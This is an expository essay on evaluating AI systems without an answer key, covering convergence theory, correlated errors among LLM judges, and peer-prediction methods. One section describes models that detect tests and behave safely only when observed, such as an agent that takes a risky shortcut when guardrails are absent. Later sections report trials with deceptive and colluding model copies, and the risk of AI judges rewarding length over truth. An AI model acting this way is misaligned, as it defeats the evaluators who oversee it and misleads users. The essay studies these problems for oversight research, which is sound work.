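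Other critics would change the theory of credence. Brian Weatherson lets a rational person have a range of credences in H instead of one exact number. Adam Elga gives up *countable additivity*, the rule that the probability of an endless list of mutually exclusive possibilities is the sum of their probabilities. On either approach, a Bayesian doesn't have to be certain of converging. Huttegger (2022), in *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth*, keeps the basic rules but adds infinitely large and infinitely small numbers. This lets him separate the hypotheses that finite evidence can approximate from those it can't. For hypotheses it can't approximate, a Bayesian can give failure to converge a positive probability that is not infinitely small.

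Zaffora Blando asks how widespread the problem is. Credence converges to the truth on every stream if the prior gives every finite record positive probability and a long enough record always determines the quantity to within any chosen margin. A temperature whose binary digits arrive one at a time is such a quantity. But every sufficiently complex class of questions contains some for which credence fails to converge to the truth on topologically typical streams.

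The coin example seems to me decisive against reading topological typicality as a reason to expect failure.

The Bayesian theorem falls short of a convergence guarantee because it excludes a set of worlds to which the evaluator's own prior gives probability zero. Citing "convergence with probability 1" therefore doesn't by itself give a colleague with a different prior a reason to expect convergence.

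### A counterexample nobody would ever see

In *Modes of Convergence to the Truth*, Lin (2022) drops the assumption that any non-black raven would eventually turn up. In what he calls the hard raven problem, the researcher assumes only that ravens don't change colour. This allows a world where a demon always hides a white raven behind the researcher's back. The researcher would see only black ravens for ever, just as in a world where all ravens are black, so a method that converges to the truth in one world must fail in the other.

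For a Bayesian, this is the two-world example again. As black ravens accumulate, the researcher rules out more and more of the worlds where a non-black one would have appeared. In the limit, she is left with her initial ratio of credence in the normal world to credence in the demon's. If she starts at 99 to 1, she ends up about 99 per cent sure that all ravens are black, compared with about 1 per cent if she starts at 1 to 99. Lin complains that Bayesians have seldom given any reason to prefer one starting ratio to the other.

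One solution is to ask only about ravens that somebody will observe, which is how Schulte and Juhl read such generalisations. Lin doesn't think scientists should have to limit their questions like this. Testers of a citation-writing model can hardly do so, because its customers will rely on citations the testers never saw.

Lin instead looks for the highest achievable standard. He requires a method to be stable, to converge on a *maximal domain* (no other method converges in all the same worlds and more), and to converge *almost everywhere*. This last condition is topological. Among the worlds where a given answer is true, the method may fail in some, but any finite record must have a possible continuation that rules out all the worlds where it fails.

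Ordinary induction meets this standard. It fails only in the demon worlds, which are thin among the worlds where some raven isn't black. After any run of black ravens, a white one could still appear and rule out every demon world. A *counterinductive* method, which answers "no" as long as every observed raven is black, is right in the demon worlds but wrong in every world where all ravens are black. A sceptic who suspends judgement until a non-black raven appears also never reaches the truth in the worlds where all ravens are black.

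Stability excludes subtler evasions. The researcher also sees things that aren't ravens, so a method could answer "no" until it sees its first pigeon and follow ordinary induction from then on. Among the worlds where all ravens are black, it fails only in the one where nothing but black ravens ever appears, so it still converges almost everywhere. But if a white raven turns up after the pigeon, the method has held the true answer, dropped it and returned to it, which violates stability. Lin proves that only inductive methods meet all three conditions.

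This is a good argument that induction is the best available policy by a certain standard, but it doesn't make hidden counterexamples improbable. "Thin" is a topological notion, and the coin example shows how much such notions can differ from probability. This hardly matters with ravens, since nobody takes the demon seriously. But a model that fabricates citations only in a language nobody tests is more likely, and induction will always give the wrong answer about it.

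In *A General Theory of (Identification in the) Limit and Convergence*, Lin proposes another criterion of success for cases where even an endless stream of data doesn't determine the right answer. It uses a kind of convergence between pointwise and uniform. He means it to complement the classic criterion, since a method can meet either one without the other.

### Mathematical questions that proof leaves open

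In mathematics, calculation can take the place of observation. For example, it can determine whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) presents an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them day by day while a slow theorem prover produces theorems. Each probability is treated as the market price of a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The algorithm is a *logical inductor*, meaning that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits against its prices while risking only a limited loss.

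The prices converge for much the same reason that Bayesian credences do. If the price of a sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could repeatedly buy a share below 40 cents, sell it above 60 and gain at least 20 cents each time. The price tends to $1 if the sentence is provable and to $0 if it is refutable.

An *undecidable* sentence is one that the axioms neither prove nor refute, and its price tends to a number strictly between 0 and 1. If the price tended to 0, a trader with $1 could spend 50 cents on one share when the price fell below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it fell below 25 cents, and so on, collecting an unlimited number of shares for a dollar. Since the axioms never refute the sentence, each share could still be worth $1. Garrabrant and colleagues count such possible gains as profit, so this trader would beat the market. Betting against the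 sentence in a similar way keeps the price from tending to $1.

The logical inductor's market values shares by the combinations of truth and falsehood that are still consistent with the theorems proved so far, so it can count gains that no proof will ever confirm. Once "P or Q" is a theorem, for example, a share in P and a share in Q are together worth at least $1, even if neither sentence is ever proved. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that a market that paid only when someone proved a sentence would be pricing the sentence's provability.

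Kurt Gödel proved that Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. Nearly all mathematicians believe it is consistent. Yet a logical inductor working from those axioms will converge to a probability below 1 for the sentence stating this. Even the full set of theorems provable from the axioms doesn't settle the sentence, just as the judge's verdicts don't settle whether World A or World B is actual.

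It is also impossible to compute how long the price of a provable sentence will take to approach $1. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and any price below $1, a day after which the sentence would always trade above that price if it were provable. We could then test whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking whether its price was still too low after one of those days. The test would always end, because the price of an unprovable sentence doesn't approach $1. But no program can decide in general which sentences are provable, so no program can calculate these waiting times.

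The guarantee doesn't cover any particular day. If someone set all the prices to 0 on the 23rd day, the result would still be a logical inductor, so Carnap's objection about the long run applies here too. Logical inductors learn sensible averages before a proof is found. If nobody can efficiently predict the late digits of π, the probability they assign to such a digit being a 7 tends to 10 per cent. But a conjecture that has traded at 80 cents for years may turn out to be provable, refutable or undecidable, and we can't tell which from its price.

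### Models that can recognise a test

Companies test AI models to find out how they will behave in use. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, treats this as a question of identifiability. In his framework, a hypothesis about a model specifies how it would act in every possible interaction. Its actions may depend on the conversation so far and also on a *signal*, which is anything the model can observe that is correlated with the test, such as an artificial style of prompt. His theorem has three assumptions:

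- *Finite evaluation*: the tester observes the model's behaviour in only a finite set of interactions.
- *Conditional behaviour*: the hypotheses under consideration include some on which the model's actions depend on the signal.
- *Hidden difference*: two of the hypotheses agree about every interaction in the test but disagree about some interaction outside it.

Therefore, no test confined to those interactions can show which of the two hypotheses is true. The proof multiplies the probabilities of the model's successive actions. These probabilities are the same under both hypotheses within the test, so every possible record is equally probable under both, and repeating the test doesn't help.

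Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that has to cross a bridge over lava. In each of 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails line the bridge. An agent that takes the safe path when it sees guardrails, and a risky shortcut when it doesn't, behaves perfectly in every test. In use, half the layouts have no guardrails, so the agent takes the shortcut in those. A few tests without guardrails would reveal this behavior, but another thousand with them would not.

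This theorem depends almost entirely on the assumption of a hidden difference. If two hypotheses make the same predictions about everything a test could show, the test can't separate them, whether or not the model notices the test. The signal matters because it gives the model a way to behave differently inside and outside the test. Santos-Grueiro calls the theorem illustrative and says that it isn't a universal impossibility result. An evaluator with good reason to think that the model behaves similarly in both settings could reject the assumption.

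Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on that difference. Let I be the information that the model's observations carry about whether it is in a test or in use, when the two are equally likely. Let V be the largest difference between test and use in the probability of any kind of action. Then V ≤ √(2I). If the observations carry no information, behaviour must be the same in both settings. If they fully reveal the setting, I is about 0.69. If I is 0.005, V is at most 0.1.

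This result is more useful than the theorem because it gives testers a target, though one that is hard to reach. With V at 0.1, a model that never causes harm in tests could still do so in 10 per cent of real cases. To bring that down to one in 1,000, the value of I would have to be at most 0.0000005. Any difference between the test questions and what customers ask also counts towards I. Even if testers fail to build a program that can tell the two apart, a better program, or the model itself, might succeed.

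### What one run leaves open

Similarly, an evaluator can't tell from a single run whether an AI data analyst took its answer from the data. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* proves that for any record of a run, there could be two agents that produce exactly this record from the original data, but if the data were altered, one would follow the new data and the other would repeat its old answer. An evaluator who sees only the original run has the same information about both agents, so they can't tell them apart however carefully they read it.

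In one run, the experimenters deleted PECAM1, the gene that identifies endothelial cells, from the dataset and then asked an agent which gene identifies these cells, which line blood vessels. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing but chose it anyway, as the only option left, and the benchmark marked the answer fully correct.

To find out which answers were based on the data, the experimenters made several versions of each dataset and ran the agent on all of them. Some versions only shuffled or renamed items, so the answer should have stayed the same. Others removed the evidence, so the agent should have changed its answer or said that the data couldn't support one. The rest reversed the evidence, for example by moving a gene's activity to another type of cell, so the answer should have changed to match. Across these versions, an agent that relies on the data gives a different set of answers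 from one that relies on memory.

On 18 questions about single-cell data, agents built on Anthropic's Claude models gave the right answer 95 per cent of the time with the data and 83 per cent without any data. But they were right and also responded properly to both the removal of the data and the reversal of the evidence only 41 per cent of the time. On ten of the tasks, hiding the gene names raised the share of runs that followed reversed evidence from 58 to 93 per cent, which suggests that the agents' prior knowledge had been competing with the data. Remembered answers can be correct, but agents cannot rely on memory for a question that nobody has answered yet.

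Rerunning the agents on altered datasets restores only some identifiability, because two agents could agree on every dataset the experimenters tried and differ on the next one. The experimenters also had to know how the answer *should* change. They worked this out with a statistic chosen in advance, such as which cell type had the highest average activity of a gene. Only 22 of the benchmark's 193 questions could be decided this way, and the experimenters dropped four of those because the data didn't support the official answer.

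Sometimes evaluators can predict how an agent's answer should change without knowing the correct answer. If they swap the labels of two treatments in a dataset, an agent that said the first worked better should now say the second did. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* uses such a check on synthetic genetics problems, comparing the agent's new answer with its original answer, transformed to match the change in the data. Because the check doesn't use the correct answer, it can test whether the agent responds to the data even when its original answer was wrong, but an agent that always picks the worse treatment would also pass.

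With enough verdicts, the evaluator can use the same idea to tell World A from World B without knowing the correct answer to any question. Suppose the evaluator gives the judge the opposite of each yes-no answer, and the judge treats these as it treated the originals. In World A, 40 per cent of the opposite answers are right, so the perfect judge passes 40 per cent. In World B, half of them are right, so the judge passes 60 per cent, as before.

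The system's accuracy is still not identifiable. In World C, only 40 per cent of the original answers are right, and the judge is wrong every time. It passes the 60 per cent that are wrong, and when it marks the opposite answers it passes 40 per cent, as in World A. To exclude World C, the evaluator has to assume that the judge is right more often than wrong.

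## Estimating accuracy from agreement between judges

A single judge's marks are not enough to determine the system's accuracy, even when the judge also marks the opposite of every answer. With several judges, an evaluator can count how often each pair agrees. If the judges' mistakes are unrelated and most judges do better than chance, these counts are enough to work out each judge's accuracy without knowing any of the correct answers.

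### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, calculated how likely a majority vote is to be correct. His jury theorem concerns a yes-no question and makes two assumptions:

- *Competence*: every voter has the same probability of being right, and it is above one half.
- *Independence*: whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether another is.

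The majority's chance of being right then rises with the number of judges and approaches 100 per cent. Three judges who are each right 70 per cent of the time will reach a correct majority 78 per cent of the time, nine judges 90 per cent and fifteen about 95 per cent. By the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes in a big panel will be close to 70 per cent, which is a majority. If each judge is right only 40 per cent of the time, a big panel is almost certain to be wrong. The same is true of a majority vote over many samples from a model that usually errs.

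This guarantee is only pointwise, meaning that the number of judges needed depends on how accurate they are. A panel of judges who are each right 51 per cent of the time needs nearly 6,800 members to reach a correct majority 95 per cent of the time. An evaluator who wants to fix the number of judges in advance therefore has to assume a minimum accuracy, such as 70 per cent.

The theorem requires the judges to be conditionally independent, meaning that their mistakes are unrelated. Good judges will often agree because they are both right, and this doesn't violate the assumption. *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies* defines conditional independence for two medical tests as meaning that, if we know an animal's true status, learning the result of one test shouldn't change what we expect from the other.

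Judges can violate this condition just by finding the same questions hard. Suppose every judge is always right on the easy half of the questions and right 40 per cent of the time on the hard half. Each judge is then 70 per cent accurate, but a large panel will be right on the easy half and almost always wrong on the hard half, so its accuracy tends to 50 per cent. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the general rule for repeated samples from one language model. As samples accumulate, the accuracy of the most common answer tends to the share of questions on which the model gives the correct answer more often than any other. Samples from the same model had correlations of 0.53 to 0.97, where 0 would mean independence.

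### Two tests and no gold standard

Condorcet's theorem gives the accuracy of the majority if you already know the accuracy of the judges. But veterinary scientists often have two imperfect tests for a disease and no way to establish which animals have it, so they can't check either test's results against the truth.

In 1980 Hui and Walter showed how to estimate the accuracy of two tests by using both on two populations. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the method's assumptions. The disease must be more common in one population than in the other, each test must be equally accurate in both populations, and the tests must be conditionally independent given the animal's true status.

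A test's sensitivity, Se, is the share of infected animals that it reports as positive, and its specificity, Sp, is the share of healthy animals that it reports as negative. If a share p of the population is infected, the probability that both tests are positive is

Se₁ × Se₂ × p + (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × (1 − p).

The first product covers infected animals that both tests catch, and the second covers healthy animals that both wrongly flag. The probabilities can be multiplied because the tests are independent.

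Two tests can give four possible pairs of results, and the pairs' shares add up to 1, so each population supplies three independent numbers and two populations supply six. There are also six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two infection rates. If the infection rates were equal, the second population would only repeat the numbers from the first. *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* gives Hui and Walter's general condition for having enough numbers: R tests need at least R/(2^(R−1) − 1) populations. By this condition, two tests need at least two populations and three tests need at least one.

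An evaluator could apply the method to two AI judges, using answers from a strong system and a weak one as the two populations. The method would assume that each judge works equally well on both, which is doubtful. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a judge's error rates can depend on which records of agents' work it reads, so an evaluator can't generally assume that the rates for one agent hold for another.

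Dawid and Skene published a method for any number of raters in 1979. It starts with provisional answers, such as the majority's. It estimates each rater's error rates against those answers, then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to the raters who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. It produces an estimate of how often each rater makes each kind of mistake and a probability for each possible answer to every question. This method also assumes that raters' mistakes are conditionally independent.

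### Three judges

With three judges, the calculation can be done by hand. A judge's mark is +1 if it marks an answer right and −1 if it marks the answer wrong. Each answer also has a truth value, which is +1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. The mark times the truth value is +1 when the judge is correct and −1 when it is mistaken. If the judge's accuracy is a, this product averages a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1, which is 0 for a judge that tosses a coin and 1 for a perfect judge.

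The evaluator doesn't know the truth values, but they cancel when she multiplies two judges' marks together, because the truth value then appears twice and its square is 1. Suppose the judges err independently and are equally likely to err on right and wrong answers. The average product of the marks of judges 1 and 2 is then

(2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1).

She can calculate this average from the marks alone, because it equals the two judges' agreement rate minus their disagreement rate.

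Let the accuracies be 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Judges 1 and 2 agree on 74 per cent of answers, judges 1 and 3 on 66 per cent, and judges 2 and 3 on 62 per cent. The average products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. To isolate judge 1, she multiplies the two averages that involve it and divides by the one that doesn't:

(2a₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

So 2a₁ − 1 is 0.8 and a₁ is 0.9. The same steps return 0.8 and 0.7 for the other two judges.

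The system's accuracy then follows from the earlier formula for a judge with known error rates. If judge 1 marks 720 of 1,000 answers as right, the estimated accuracy is (0.72 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1), or 77.5 per cent.

But 0.64 has two square roots. Taking −0.8 instead of 0.8 gives judge 1 an accuracy of 0.1, and the other judges then come out at 0.2 and 0.3. Judges this bad would produce the same three averages, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. The evaluator therefore has to assume that judges beat chance, as she did to exclude World C, but she only needs to assume this of most of them. If one judge were usually wrong and the other two were good, the bad judge would disagree with both more often than not, so she could identify it.

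The estimates also need judges that are clearly better than chance. With 1,000 answers, random variation typically shifts each average by about 0.03, so the estimate for judge 1 would still be within a few percentage points of 90. But if judge 3 were right only 51 per cent of the time, its average products with the other judges would be 0.016 and 0.012, which are smaller than the random variation. This guarantee is therefore also only pointwise, because the number of answers needed grows without limit as a judge's accuracy approaches chance.

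Real judges may be better at recognising right answers than at catching wrong ones. *FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) restates a theorem by Jaffe and colleagues that covers this case. The evaluator subtracts each judge's average mark from that judge's marks, then multiplies the results for pairs and triples of judges and averages the products over all answers. The evaluator uses the averages for triples to work out how far the share of right answers is from one half, and combines this with the other averages to determine each judge's sensitivity and specificity. The theorem again assumes that most judges do better than chance and that any three are conditionally independent. Under these assumptions, the typical error of the estimates halves when the number of answers quadruples.

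### What shared mistakes do to the estimate

Now suppose three judges are each 70 per cent accurate, but on half the questions they all give one common verdict, which is right 70 per cent of the time. On the other half they judge independently. The average product of two judges' marks is 1 where they share a verdict and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 elsewhere, so overall it is 0.58. The formula gives

(2a − 1)² = 0.58 × 0.58 / 0.58 = 0.58,

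which makes each judge's estimated accuracy 88 per cent. More questions would only bring the estimate closer to 88, when the truth is 70.

The evaluator could not detect the problem from the marks. If the system is right 80 per cent of the time, these judges produce each combination of marks exactly as often as three independent judges, each 88 per cent accurate, would when marking a system that is right 66 per cent of the time. The evaluator would therefore overestimate the judges' accuracy and underestimate the system's. She would also expect the majority to be right on 96 per cent of answers, when it would be right on 74 per cent.

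A fourth judge that shared the same verdicts would give her some warning. All four would agree on 62.4 per cent of answers, while four independent judges with 88 per cent accuracy would agree on 60.2 per cent. With a few thousand answers she could detect the difference and conclude that the judges aren't independent. She still couldn't work out their real accuracy without knowing what connects their verdicts.

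Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that tests often work similarly, for example by measuring the same substance in the blood, and that every test may miss mild cases. Ignoring these connections between tests can bias the estimates of their accuracy and of how common the disease is.

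### How far language models' errors coincide

AI judges can make the same mistakes for many reasons, including similar training data and methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent for random choices. Among 71 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 60 and 33 per cent. Errors were more alike among models from the same company, and also among accurate models from different companies.

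Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. Each such judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it passed wrong answers that matched its own mistakes. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked correct answers wrong when its own answer was wrong. This is also a problem for the two-population method, because a judge's error rates depend on which model wrote the answers.

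Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with an index that corrects for accuracy. The correction matters because two independent models that are each 90 per cent accurate will agree on at least 81 per cent of questions just by both being right. The index is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

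where the expected agreement is that of independent models with the same accuracies. It counts two different wrong answers as disagreement, and it takes into account how much probability each model gives to each option.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers by 39 models to difficult questions, without an answer key. They used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to the judges. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this is legitimate, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. When corrected for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was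 more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51 per cent against 41 per cent).

They also grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty seemed to explain little of this, and they don't claim to know the cause.

A common way to express shared errors is the *effective number* of judges. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their average error rate varies as much as that of

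n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ. With ρ at 0.39, even a million judges would be worth fewer than three. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a matching result for error itself. When every pair of models is equally correlated, the probability that the panel is wrong tends to a fixed limit, which need not be zero.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label served as the correct answer. The panel was right on 72.0 per cent of pairs, and its best member on 71.8 per cent. A simulation of independent judges with the same error rates, adjusted for how much people disagreed about each pair, predicted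 that the panel would be right on about 94 per cent. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if they were independent. The panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent expected from independent judges.

For ambiguous sentences, the most common human label may only be the most popular reading, so some of the panel's "errors" may be reasonable. But Kohli found an even higher error correlation, 0.44, on 1,000 items from RewardBench, where one response in each pair is definitely better. On the sentence questions, asking the judges to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Choosing the best judge from each of the seven families reduced the effective number of judges from 2.2 to 1.9, because the best judges tended to fail on the same difficult items.

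Newer models share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different companies. Each chose the better response in 91 to 93 per cent of RewardBench pairs, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

| Panel | Average accuracy of members | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority |
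|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models, sentence pairs (Kohli) | 68% | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% |
| Five small open-weight models, RewardBench (Hossain and colleagues) | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, RewardBench (Hossain and colleagues) | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five small models, RewardBench (Hossain and colleagues) | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

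The effective number doesn't measure accuracy. The three frontier judges had the lowest effective number in the table but the most accurate majority vote. Their verdicts don't provide separate evidence about one another, which an evaluator needs to estimate accuracy from agreement.

Shared errors also distort comparisons between systems. Hossain and colleagues drew samples of 100 response pairs and tested whether ten judges significantly preferred one side. In up to 28 per cent of the samples, the preference was significant only if the test counted all 1,000 votes as separate observations.

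Majority voting does worse than a good single judge when many of the voters are weak and make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote among fifteen models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions and the best single model on 90.5 per cent, though for 98.4 per cent of questions at least one model had the right answer.

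*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) offers evidence on the other side. It used agreement with other companies' models to choose among several solutions that one model had written for each problem. On seven benchmarks, this selected correct solutions at least as often as having the first model check its own work, and on six of them the gain was between 1.4 and 20 percentage points. These results are compatible with Kohli's. Agreement can help pick the better of two answers without revealing how often either is right, and a model checking its own work is a weak baseline. Open-ended problems also have many possible wrong answers, so models that are wrong may disagree with each other, whereas two judges that both wrongly mark an answer "right" always agree.

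### Correcting for dependence

Dawid and Skene's method doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. In Kohli's sentence test, it was right on 70.7 per cent of pairs, slightly fewer than a plain majority vote. Even when Kohli used the correct answers to calculate the weights, they closed less than 1 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. Lee and colleagues found that in 7 of 10 settings, the method of Jaffe and colleagues chose correct responses less often than a simple average of the judges' scores did.

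Their own method, FUSE, uses a check for conditional independence that needs no answer key. If the judges are conditionally independent, certain ratios between the products of three judges' marks and the products of two should be constant. FUSE turns each judge's scores into yes-no marks, using cut-off points chosen to keep these ratios as constant as possible, and then estimates accuracy from those marks. On several benchmarks it typically matched or beat methods that use some known answers.

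The check can detect dependence between judges, but passing it doesn't prove that they are independent. In the example where all judges are 70 per cent accurate and share a verdict on half the questions, every pair behaves alike, and so does every group of three. The ratios are therefore constant, and the judges would pass even though they are dependent. FUSE therefore relies on the assumption that any dependence it fails to detect is harmless. Good results on benchmarks with known answers support that assumption only for similar questions.

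Another remedy is to include the dependence in the model. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* does this for four tests for a disease of sheep and goats. Two of the tests measure the same biological process, so the model has an extra term that lets them agree more often than independent tests would. For AI judges, *CARE* (2026) models scores as depending on an answer's true quality and on hidden influences that several judges share. It proves that quality can be recovered without an answer key if the scores have a particular structure, in which quality is the dominant influence.

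This last assumption is crucial because if all the judges preferred long answers to correct ones, length would be the dominant influence on their scores, and nobody could tell from the scores alone that it wasn't quality. Veterinary scientists have some protection because they know what their tests react to, but nobody has comparable knowledge of why two language models make the same mistake. *Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae* warns that estimates of this kind always depend to some extent on the statistical model that produced them.

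Evaluators can also use outside information. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure judges' accuracy and find the mistakes they share. This assumes that judges behave the same way on new questions as on the trusted ones. *JuryProbe* (2026) identifies cases where a panel's approval of a factual claim is likely to reflect shared errors, and sends those claims to be checked against source material, which requires reliable sources on the subject. An evaluator with neither trusted examples nor reliable sources can still draw a few conclusions without assuming that judges make errors independently. For example, when two judges give opposite marks, at least one of them is wrong.

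### Rewarding judges for honest reports

The methods so far take the judges' marks as given. *Peer prediction* instead pays judges, or trains AI models, according to how their reports relate to other judges' reports. It is designed to make honesty the most rewarding policy when nobody can check the answers.

Rewarding judges simply for agreeing would fail, because it can give them a reason to hide faults. Suppose 90 per cent of a system's answers are right, and two judges each have 80 per cent accuracy and make independent mistakes. If one judge thinks an answer is wrong, the answer still has a 69 per cent chance of being right, because most answers are. The other judge then has a 62 per cent chance of passing it, so the first judge is more likely to agree with the second by passing it too.

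Peer prediction rewards a report for improving a forecast of the other judge's report. In the version by Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, a separate model called the expert makes the forecasts, and the score is

log P(other report, given this report) − log P(other report).

With no information, the expert gives a 74 per cent chance that the other judge will pass the answer. An honest report of "wrong" lowers this to 62 per cent, which is the correct figure given what the first judge saw. With natural logarithms, the honest judge's expected score is about 0.037. Reporting "right" would raise the forecast to 78 per cent, further from the correct figure, and give an expected score of −0.036. The judge therefore does better by reporting honestly, even though it expects the other judge to disagree.

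Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* (2004) scores answers without a separate expert. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. For example, if 30 per cent of judges mark a proof wrong when the typical prediction was 15 per cent, "wrong" scores log(0.30/0.15), or about 0.69. "Right" scores log(0.70/0.85), or about −0.19, although most judges chose it. Respondents also earn points for accurate predictions.

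The serum works because an honest respondent treats her own opinion as a sample of what others think. Someone who has noticed an error in the proof expects more people to have noticed it than someone who hasn't, so she expects "wrong" to be more common than respondents predict on average. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) describes the model behind this reasoning, in which respondents start with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed and each opinion is an independent draw from that distribution. The paper uses the serum's score as a reward to train language models against sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

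### What the honesty theorem leaves open

Qiu and colleagues state a standard theorem for peer prediction. If everyone shares the same prior beliefs about how the judges' answers are related, honest reporting is an *equilibrium*, meaning that no one can expect to gain by changing policy alone. No other equilibrium gives a higher reward. They also prove an approximate version for people with different beliefs, provided that those beliefs come from a common distribution and differ only within a limit, and that the groups of judges and experts are large enough.

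Other equilibria remain, however. If every judge marks every answer "right", no report helps to predict another, and everyone scores zero. A judge who started reporting honestly would still score zero, because the others would mark everything "right" regardless. The judges could also all swap "right" and "wrong". An expert that knew about the swap could forecast as well as before, so the judges would score as much as honest ones. The three-judge calculation had the same ambiguity, since accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 fitted as well as 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7.

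The theorem compares honesty only with policies that alter the judge's own answer. Real judges could base their reports on some other feature of the output, such as its length. Suppose half the answers are right, half are long, and length is unrelated to correctness. Honest judges with 80 per cent accuracy would score about 0.07 on average. If the judges instead passed all the long answers and failed the rest, an expert that knew this could predict every report, and the judges would score 0.69. A reward for predictability could therefore train AI judges to rely on length, because it is easier to agree on than truth.

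Honest reports can also be false, because honesty in the theorem means reporting one's own answer, whatever its source. The three chemistry judges with the faulty textbook would report what they believe, and their reports would predict one another very well. To infer the truth from honest reports, an evaluator still needs Condorcet's assumptions or a substitute for them.

### Trials on language models

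Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction on 37,079 questions in 85 subjects, using the known answers only to check the results. In one experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores over low-scoring ones. Llama regained most of the lost accuracy, although the model that produced the scores was about one-sixtieth its size. Using a much larger model as an ordinary judge worked less well.

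Small experts could also tell honest models from deceptive ones, even when the models under test were more than 100 times as large as the expert. Ordinary AI judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the method works with weak experts because they can't solve the problem themselves and so rely more on the reports, which means a misleading report harms their forecasts more.

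The scores were a much less reliable measure of truth in some subjects than in others. Across groups of questions, the correlation between a model's score and its accuracy was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The correlation between scores and the correctness of individual answers also varied with the choice of expert, from 0.19 with an expert of half a billion parameters to −0.16 with one of seven billion. The experimenters advise choosing the expert by testing candidates on questions with known answers, so the method still relies on an answer key at one step.

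The theorem doesn't cover judges who collude. In one test with four copies of the same model, the seven-billion-parameter expert scored honest answers higher when one copy was deceptive, but scored deceptive answers higher when two or three were. A much smaller expert still scored honest answers higher when two copies were deceptive, but its results were mixed when three were.

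## What logical consistency can rule out

The estimates and rewards described so far depend on assumptions about how judges come to be right or wrong. Disagreement between judges supports some conclusions without any such assumption.

### What disagreement proves

Suppose two judges disagree on 200 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Exactly one of them is wrong on each of the 200, so their errors total at least 200. At least one judge therefore made 100 or more errors and is at most 90 per cent accurate, but the answers alone don't show which judge it is.

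The total number of errors could be much higher than 200, because the judges may both be wrong on some of the 800 questions where they agree. If they are both wrong on c of those questions, the total is 200 + 2c. Both judges could be 90 per cent accurate if c is 0, or 10 per cent accurate if c is 800. But their accuracies can't differ by more than 20 percentage points. If the first judge were known to be right on 950 of the 1,000 questions, the second would have to be right on between 750 and 850.

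Complete agreement between two judges shows only that they are equally accurate. If they agree on all 1,000 questions, they could both be right every time, wrong every time or anything in between.

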